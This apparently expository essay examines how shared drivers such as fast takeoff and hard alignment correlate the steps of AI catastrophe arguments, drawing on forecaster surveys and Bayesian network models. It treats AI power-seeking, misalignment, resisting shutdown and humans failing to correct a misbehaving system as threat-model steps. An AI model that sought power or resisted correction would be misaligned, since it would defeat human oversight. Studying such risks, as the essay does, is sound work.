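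These rules of thumb are close to being drivers. The first is roughly a belief in fast takeoff, and the second combines race intensity with low competence. When forecasters have to assume that an earlier premise is true although they thought it unlikely, they should also doubt the rule of thumb that made it seem unlikely, but it is much easier to change only the one prediction.

The other reason, which the author considered more important, is that people don't defer enough to whoever has been right so far. Suppose a trader bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. The trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated. Similarly, a sceptic who sees the first three premises come true should start to trust the pessimist who predicted them. Carlsmith had this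 kind of update in mind when he considered that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

A theorem about idealised reasoners supports this. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements that turn out to be true, such a reasoner eventually becomes almost certain of the next one. But the theorem concerns what happens as the number of statements grows without limit, so it does not establish how much trust a pessimist has earned after three or five true ones.

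Shared rules of thumb could explain why the reviewers' estimates correlate. Deference is a guide to how much a sceptic should revise the later estimates if the earlier premises come true, and it would be good advice even if the reviewers' estimates had not correlated.

### Superforecasters

In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made the final updates to their forecasts in May.

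| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Compared with Carlsmith in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 15 points higher |
| Incentives | 90% | 10 points higher |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 18 points higher |
| Power-Seeking | 25% | 40 points lower |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 35 points lower |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 55 points lower |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology and far more optimistic about what would follow, a pattern that a single general mood would not produce. Greater faith in institutions could explain their low estimates for Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, which both depend on how people respond to failures, but not their low estimate for Catastrophe, which is mainly a judgement about values.

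Part of the pattern may be due to timing, since two more years of rapid progress could have raised anybody's estimates for the first two premises. The table also compares a group with one man, so superforecasters who were gloomier than their colleagues about one premise may still have been gloomier about the others. Good Judgment's individual forecasts are public, so anyone could repeat the correlation analysis with nearly twice as many people.

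Forecasters might also work backwards from a total they already believe. The superforecasters' first three medians multiply to 42%, so someone who accepted them but believed the overall risk was 1% would have to give the last three premises a combined probability of 2.4%. Mood makes a person's estimates rise and fall together, while a fixed total makes some fall when others rise. If both are at work, their effects could cancel out and leave correlations near zero, even though neither has anything to do with how AI would develop.

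A survey of 42 readers of internet forums about AI risk is also evidence against a single mood driving all the estimates. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found that the 14 who called themselves experts were more worried overall than the rest, but nearly all of the difference came from their estimates of whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Non-experts put the chance at about one in two, and experts at about one in four. The two groups broadly agreed on the other steps, including how hard alignment is.

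Carlsmith has said that the superforecasters' lower total made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He did not change it much, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their skill is less proven on long-term questions.

### Direct guesses and multiplied estimates

The superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%. Multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives about 0.2%. This difference does not necessarily mean that they underestimated the links between the premises in their separate estimates and corrected for this in their direct answer.

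But medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two premises. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%.

Ben Garfinkel's review avoids this problem because he made both estimates himself. His estimates for the separate premises multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought splitting the argument into so many parts might have biased him downwards. That is plausible, but the discrepancy does not show which number was better, because a direct guess may reflect a vague mood more than a careful estimate of each step does.

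Bates's respondents were more consistent. Their direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the product of their estimates for each step. People's estimates for the steps therefore do not always conflict with their estimate of the total, though people who answer a survey on an AI risk forum have probably thought about the total before.

Bates's next step shows why correlation between people matters. Bates simulated 5,000 possible views of the risk, each time taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. The typical risk, measured by the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from a simple calculation that ignored the uncertainty.

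The random mixing separates each person's answers from one another, so any correlation between them is lost. If half of the respondents gave all five steps 80% and the other half gave them all 20%, mixing would lower the average total from 16.4% to 3.1%, as in the earlier five-step example. Mixing doesn't distort the result only if people's answers are uncorrelated, and Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to this. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes instead from using a geometric mean, which gives far more weight to very low estimates than an ordinary average does.

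### Sceptics and worriers

One way to detect a general mood in forecasters' estimates is to ask about dangers unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and every other source of extinction in the study, but the gap was much larger for AI. So the two groups probably do differ in general pessimism, but that difference does not account for most of their disagreement about AI.

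*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The participants spent dozens of hours on the project, reading each other's arguments and meeting on video calls. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who changed their minds credited events in the news.

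The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far better than humans at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These questions cover most of the catastrophe argument. The concerned group was more pessimistic on all four, which is the pattern a general mood would produce.

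But the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Both groups also thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

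This looks more like a disagreement about how fast the world changes than a difference in mood. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that change is usually slow, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. How much a person trusts such arguments could raise or lower their estimate for every step that rests mainly on theory, even if the steps themselves are not linked.

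The participants believed that some events would tell them a lot about the total risk. At least half of each group had a question at least as informative as the one in this hypothetical example. A concerned forecaster starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The forecaster's estimate falls to about 6% if the event happens and rises to about 30% if it doesn't. The most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

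Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own members changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only if important new information comes out. But if people take their views on several steps from the same colleagues, those views will be correlated whether or not the steps are.

### Clusters of belief

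The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so the project cannot show whether AI experts in general fall into two camps. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and reports that they do. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The other camp sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

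The belief that AI is a tool without goals of its own bears on the misalignment step of the catastrophe argument, and the belief that people can turn it off bears on the missed correction step. Someone who holds the first belief has a good reason to hold the second, because a tool without goals would have no reason to resist being turned off. General mood is therefore not needed to explain why the two beliefs go together.

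Field's evidence for two separate camps is also limited. The survey's map of beliefs includes every significant correlation of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Opinions spread evenly along a line from optimism to pessimism would produce such correlations too. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

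Familiarity with AI safety research might be another common cause of people's answers. Among respondents who knew the term *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The research may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek it out. When Field had the respondents read short articles about AI, their views hardly changed.

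Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined people's reasons instead of their answers to a questionnaire. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists about existential risk. Of the basic disagreements behind the two groups' conclusions, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% about what will happen, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. Present facts made up a much larger share of the arguments' premises, nearly 39%.

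One of their comparisons shows how a single disagreement can cause several others. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy differ on seven points. According to the analysis, four of these differences would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. This question is close to that of takeoff speed. The other two basic disagreements concern whether people could recover from a failure.

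If this is typical, much of the correlation between people's estimates comes from different beliefs about the state of a driver. But Koçak and colleagues stress that they studied only the reasons people express. A podcast guest who is gloomy by temperament will still offer causal arguments, and may have found them after forming a view. The researchers also used language models to classify which disagreements were basic and which followed from others.

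### Asking with the driver fixed

A better survey would ask people to estimate the probability of each step twice, first assuming a driver is present and then assuming it is absent. The table gives the answers one would expect from two pairs of forecasters for two steps. The first pair differ only in mood, while the second pair agree about how the driver works but disagree about how likely it is. Each forecaster gives the same answers for both steps.

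| Forecaster | Probability of the driver | Each step with / without the driver | Each step overall | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy mood | 50% | 65% / 65% | 65% | 42% |
| Cheerful mood | 50% | 35% / 35% | 35% | 12% |
| Expects the driver | 75% | 80% / 20% | 65% | 49% |
| Doubts the driver | 25% | 80% / 20% | 35% | 19% |

In an ordinary survey, forecasters give only the overall probability of each step, so both pairs would give the same answers, 65% and 35%. With the driver fixed, the second pair agree completely, while the first pair disagree as much as before. Real forecasters would probably fall in between. Their estimates would change with the driver, but some would remain gloomier than others about every step.

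The closest existing study is about the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 were. Participants also forecast growth and employment for each pace. The researchers checked each person's answers for consistency and asked people to revise any that were inconsistent.

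Specifying the pace of AI progress mostly did not bring forecasts closer together, as it should have if forecasters had disagreed mainly about pace. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from the same level of AI. For growth in the late 2020s, the economists' combined forecasts ranged from about 0.7% to 4.6% a year with no pace specified, and from about 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress. These ranges include each economist's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement among them.

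The result may not carry over to catastrophe, but it is a reason not to assume that people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about the drivers. They may agree that takeoff will be fast but disagree about its effects.

A version for the catastrophe argument should give some participants only the question with the driver and others only the question without it, because people who see both may give different answers just because the survey seems to expect it. The survey should also ask about unrelated dangers, as the 2022 tournament did, to measure each person's mood. It would need at least a hundred participants to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from chance. If a correlation remained after the researchers had fixed one driver, they would have to fix the others before attributing it to mood.

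The most revealing questions would be those where thinking about causes and reacting from a general mood lead to opposite answers. Suppose forecasters are asked to assume that alignment has turned out to be very hard and that misaligned systems fail their tests in obvious ways. Forecasters who think about causes should lower their estimate of the probability that developers will deploy these systems, while those who react with general gloom will raise it.

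The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains each participant's forecasts from the 2023 project, including how each possible event by 2030 would change their estimate of the total risk. Researchers could use it to check whether the same events change sceptics' and worriers' estimates by similar proportions, although it does not divide the risk into steps.

Even a perfect survey would measure only the links that forecasters believe in, and the forecasters could all be wrong in the same way. Checking whether the links are real requires evidence about what people and AI systems do. For example, researchers could compare how long developers test their models when a rival is close behind and when none is.

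## Drivers as parent nodes in probabilistic models

After asking forecasters about each step with the drivers fixed, one still has to combine their answers into a single probability of catastrophe. A standard tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each *node* stands for a variable, such as whether takeoff is fast, and each arrow runs from one variable to another whose probability depends on it. The node at the start of an arrow is a *parent* of the node at its end, so a driver is a parent of every step it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

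To find the probability of a complete outcome, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies them:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The chain rule conditions each variable on every earlier variable, while the network conditions it only on its parents. This leaves fewer probabilities to estimate, but each missing arrow assumes a conditional independence. For example, if takeoff speed is the only parent of missed correction, then once takeoff speed is known, learning about misalignment or deployment must not change the probability of missed correction.

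### Event trees without drivers

An *event tree* is simpler. It starts from one event and forks at each later one. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use such a tree for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It has four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
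- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned.
- p₄: if its goals are aligned at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change.

There are two routes to disaster, so the formula has two terms:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Very different estimates can give nearly the same total. For example, if arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment each have a 30% chance, and the chance of failing to correct the goals is 50%, the total is 20%. Growiec and Prettner offer these numbers only as illustrations, and know of no survey that has asked experts for all four.

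Competition comes up in the discussion of two forks. It pushes companies to hand decisions over to AI and leaves researchers little time to solve alignment, so a race would raise both p₂ and p₃, but the formula has no variable for it. Suppose the four 50% figures are averages over two equally likely cases. In one, a driver makes every probability 80%, and in the other they are all 20%. The probability of doom is 61% in the first case and 1.4% in the second, so the correct total is 31%, whereas using 50% for every probability in the formula gives 19%.

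One can add a driver to an event tree by making it the first fork and repeating the rest of the tree on each branch. But two drivers require four copies, and five require 32. In a network, each step appears only once, with arrows from the drivers that affect it.

### A network with two drivers

Suppose that capable systems already exist, so only misalignment, deployment and missed correction are uncertain. These steps have two independent drivers, hard alignment and fast takeoff, with invented probabilities of 40% and 30%. Hard alignment affects misalignment and deployment, and fast takeoff affects deployment and missed correction. Once both drivers are known, the three steps are independent of each other.

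| World | Probability of this world | Misalignment | Deployment | Missed correction | All three steps | Share of all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, fast takeoff | 12% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% | 58% |
| Hard alignment, slow takeoff | 28% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 9.6% | 23% |
| Easy alignment, fast takeoff | 18% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 9.6% | 15% |
| Easy alignment, slow takeoff | 42% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1.2% | 4% |

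Weighting the "all three steps" column by the probability of each world gives a total of 11.8%. Averaged over the four worlds, the probability of misalignment is 44%, of deployment 51% and of missed correction 38%. Multiplying these averages gives only 8.5%. Worlds with both drivers make up 12% of futures but account for 58% of catastrophes.

Misalignment and missed correction are independent in this network because they share no parent and their parents are independent. The dependence among the steps comes from deployment, which shares one parent with each of them.

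The total also depends on the direction of each effect. Hard alignment could make deployment less likely, if misaligned systems fail in obvious ways. Suppose deployment has a probability of 90% if alignment is easy and takeoff is fast, 30% if alignment is hard and takeoff is slow, and 60% in the other two worlds. The probability of all three steps is then 9.6%, close to the 9.5% given by multiplying their separate probabilities. Both drivers still have large effects on the steps, but the negative correlation from alignment difficulty almost cancels the positive correlation from takeoff speed.

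### Observing and intervening

In the original network, the probability of catastrophe falls from 11.8% to 4.6% if governments force takeoff to be slow, and to 3.7% if researchers find a method that makes alignment easy. If both succeed, it falls to 1.2%. The two separate reductions add up to more than 11.8% because catastrophes in worlds with both fast takeoff and hard alignment count towards both reductions.

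In this model, forcing takeoff to be slow changes the other probabilities exactly as much as learning that it will be slow, because neither driver has a parent for a slow takeoff to be evidence about. But deployment does have parents, so learning that developers have deployed their systems raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 42% and the probability of hard alignment from 40% to 54%. Given deployment, the probability that the systems are misaligned and nobody corrects the failure is 23.2%.

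Now suppose that a thief releases the systems and would have done so whatever the state of the drivers. The systems are still in use, but their release is no longer evidence of a fast takeoff or hard alignment, so the probability that they are misaligned and that nobody corrects the failure is only 16.7%. To calculate the effect of an intervention like this, one deletes the arrows into the node, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, writes the probability when the release is evidence about the drivers as P(M and C | D), and the probability under the intervention as P(M and C | do(D)).

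Confusing evidence of a risk with a cause of it could lead to bad policy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for *conditional trees*, which are simplified networks of forecasting questions. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's 2025 thesis on modelling AI risk, reproduces one set of answers. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 17%. They would raise this to 23% if there were a warning shot by 2050 in which an AI system sought power, and lower it to about 11% if there were not. A warning shot is bad news because it suggests that AI systems seek power. But hiding one from the public would not make anyone safer, and a public warning might reduce the danger by making people more careful.

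In reality, takeoff speed also has parents, including investment and the ease of AI progress. Learning that takeoff is slow might suggest that developers are not racing very hard, but forcing it to be slow, for example by limiting the number of chips, would not remove their reasons to race.

### Three attempts at AI catastrophe

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's 2016 model, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, is mainly a *fault tree*. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Six conditions must all hold:

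- A self-improving AI could become a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds such an AI.
- Measures to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

A plain fault tree would show only the conditions and the causes below each one. Barrett and Baum add *decision nodes*, which stand for things people can choose to do, such as setting up review boards for risky research or funding work on safety. These are the model's upstream variables. The same decision might both lower and raise the risk. For example, enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but it might also help them build an unsafe AI. The model has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought estimating them properly would take much more research.

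*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises a project that extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The project's model places broader conditions upstream, including progress in hardware, the race to build human-level AI, and general views about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about AI. Takeoff speed is a little further downstream and affects several later nodes, including whether people can correct a misbehaving system, how large the leading project's advantage is, and whether the economy comes to depend on AI.

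This is close to the role of fast takeoff in the two-driver example, but MTAIR's arrows do not always stand for causes. An arrow from A to B means only that information about A changes the probability of B. A general view about intelligence can therefore be a parent of several nodes without causing any of them, so the network can also represent shared evidence. The disadvantage is that someone would have to work out which arrows are causal before setting a node by hand to find the effect of a policy.

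Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, an attempt to speed up this work with language models. Meyer estimates that building each model by hand takes experts 200 to 400 hours. AMTAIR instead has a language model read a text and extract its causal claims, then look for probabilities in a second stage. In early attempts, about half of the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs on the same text produced different networks. Splitting the task into two stages helped, and lets a person check the structure before adding probabilities.

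AMTAIR treats a factor as upstream when the author of the text presents it as a cause. This is useful for comparing authors, but a driver can disappear if the author mentions it only in passing. The thesis chapter *Discussion* gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods could achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favour capability at the expense of safety. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives, but not the connection between them that makes incentives a driver.

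| Model | What is upstream | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Decisions that could reduce the risk | None given |
| MTAIR | Technical progress, competition and general views about intelligence | Experts or the user |
| AMTAIR | Whatever an author presents as a cause | A language model's reading of the text |

None of the three provides a tested set of probabilities for the drivers. MTAIR's team had planned to collect numbers from experts, but first had to find out whether the experts used words the same way. One method was to ask people to sort cards with AI safety terms into groups while explaining their choices.

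### Why the tables are hard to fill

The two-driver network needs ten numbers: one for each driver, two each for misalignment and missed correction, and four for deployment. Each additional driver doubles the table for every step it affects. If five drivers affected all four steps of the catastrophe argument, each step would need 32 numbers, or 128 in total. If each driver could be low, medium or high, the total would be 972. Many of these numbers would be for combinations that nobody has thought about, such as a slow takeoff with hard alignment, an intense race, competent governments and short timelines.

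A modeller can shorten the tables with further assumptions. In the original example, deployment depends only on the number of drivers present, so its table needs only three numbers. With five drivers, the same shortcut would reduce each step's table from 32 numbers to six. But the shortcut only works if every driver has the same effect, and it cannot represent a driver that makes one step more likely and another less likely.

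Leaving out a driver is the easiest way to shorten a table, but it also removes the dependence that the driver causes. Suppose a modeller leaves takeoff speed out of the two-driver network and gives deployment and missed correction their correct average probabilities under hard and easy alignment. The three steps keep their separate probabilities of 44%, 51% and 38%, so checking those figures would not reveal the mistake, but the probability of all three together falls from 11.8% to 10.2%.

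Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss these difficulties in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts. Five uncertain quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume no such correlations, which they consider rarely justified. But modelling the correlations adds new quantities that people also have to guess, and these guesses can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including the correlations.

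One way to allow for dependence without naming its cause is a *copula*, a mathematical function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one with a chosen pattern of dependence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk. A copula could reproduce the 11.8% in the example, but it would have no variable for takeoff speed, so it could not show how a slower takeoff would change that figure.

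Meyer also suggests calculating the best and worst cases. If one knows only that the three steps have probabilities of 44%, 51% and 38%, the probability of all three could be anything from 0% to 38%. This range is a useful warning against trusting the product too much, but it is too wide to guide most decisions.

Some of the drivers are also hard to define. Historians could measure how long takeoff lasted, but alignment difficulty is harder to observe, even afterwards. If developers align their systems, the problem may have been easy, or it may have been hard and the developers did very good work. Two forecasters could fill in identical tables even though one uses "hard" to mean ten years of research and the other a century.

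Feedback loops are another problem. Racing and short timelines may reinforce each other, but an ordinary Bayesian network cannot have arrows running both ways between two nodes. The modeller can create separate nodes for each year, so that the race in 2027 affects progress in 2028, which affects the race in 2029, but each year then needs its own set of probability tables.

Even a completed network would be almost impossible to test. The network with both drivers gave an 88% probability that no catastrophe happens, and the calculation that treated the steps as independent gave 91%. These figures are so close that the absence of a catastrophe would be very weak evidence for one over the other.

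Modellers can still check how much a conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. In the two-driver network, making alignment easy reduces the risk slightly more than making takeoff slow. But if the probability of misalignment when alignment is easy were 30% instead of 20%, making takeoff slow would reduce the risk more, to 4.9% compared with 5.6% for making alignment easy.

For this reason, many people at the workshop favoured using several imperfect models over looking for a single best one. If models with different structures rank policies in the same order, this may be enough for a decision even when their totals differ. Agreement is weaker evidence if every modeller has left out the same driver, or if the numbers come from language models trained on the same writing about AI. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity when AI systems help estimate how dangerous AI systems are.

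### Cyberattacks, where some data exist

Bayesian networks are easier to build for attacks that people carry out with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its risk scenarios as a Bayesian network. The scenarios break an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. They base these estimates partly on AI models' scores on two tests of hacking skill.

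A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so its general ability should be a parent of both steps. A modeller who treated the steps as independent would underestimate the probability of a complete attack. Researchers can at least test the same models on both kinds of task and measure how closely the results correlate.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. The networks would start with experts' estimates, each treated as though it came from a certain number of real cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert gives a phishing message a 30% chance of deceiving its target, and this counts as ten cases. If eight of the next 20 real messages succeed, the new estimate is (3 + 8)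 / (10 + 20), or about 37%. After a few hundred real cases, the expert's first guess would hardly matter. But there are no completed cases with which to correct a guess about the step from deployment to the loss of human control.

Cyber modellers can also compare their predictions with new incidents. Anthropic reported that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Modellers can test a network by checking whether it would have predicted such a campaign from the information available beforehand.

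The data still have large gaps. Databases of software weaknesses typically don't record whether an attack involved AI, and security companies may exaggerate threats that help them sell their products. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also be harder to know how well they would have done without it. These problems would be worse in a network for loss of control, which has no agreed catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could provide some evidence about detection and response, but there are few of them.

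### What a network adds to careful conditional estimates

A network and the chain rule give the same total if the forecaster has conditioned correctly. In the two-driver example, the probability of misalignment is 44%, that of deployment given misalignment is 61%, and that of missed correction given both is 44%. These multiply to 11.8%, which matches the network's result.

The 61% and the second 44% are hard to reach without a network, because the forecaster would have to update the probability of both drivers after every step, as in the earlier five-step example. For instance, if we know only that developers have deployed their systems, missed correction has a probability of 45%. Learning that the systems are also misaligned lowers it slightly, to 44%. Misalignment suggests that alignment is hard, and hard alignment already helps to explain the deployment, so a fast takeoff becomes a little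 less likely. Few people would make this adjustment by intuition. With a network, they only need to estimate each step with the drivers fixed, and the adjustments follow by arithmetic.

It is unclear whether people judge these narrower questions better in practice. Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the workshop paper, reports that cyber experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. Some older research also suggests that breaking a question into parts improves estimates. But Krys is unsure whether the improvement remains after the modeller recombines the parts, because that step depends on the structure of the model. For example, if the network is missing an arrow, the combined estimate can be poor even when an expert has answered every narrow question well.

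A network is most clearly useful for comparing partial interventions, because most policies make a driver less likely without eliminating it. In the original example, reducing the probability of a fast takeoff by ten percentage points lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.4 points, while the same reduction in the probability of hard alignment lowers it by 2.0 points. For small reductions of equal size, targeting fast takeoff is therefore better, although eliminating hard alignment would lower the risk more than eliminating fast takeoff. The three conditional estimates of 44%, 61% and 44% cannot be used to make either comparison.
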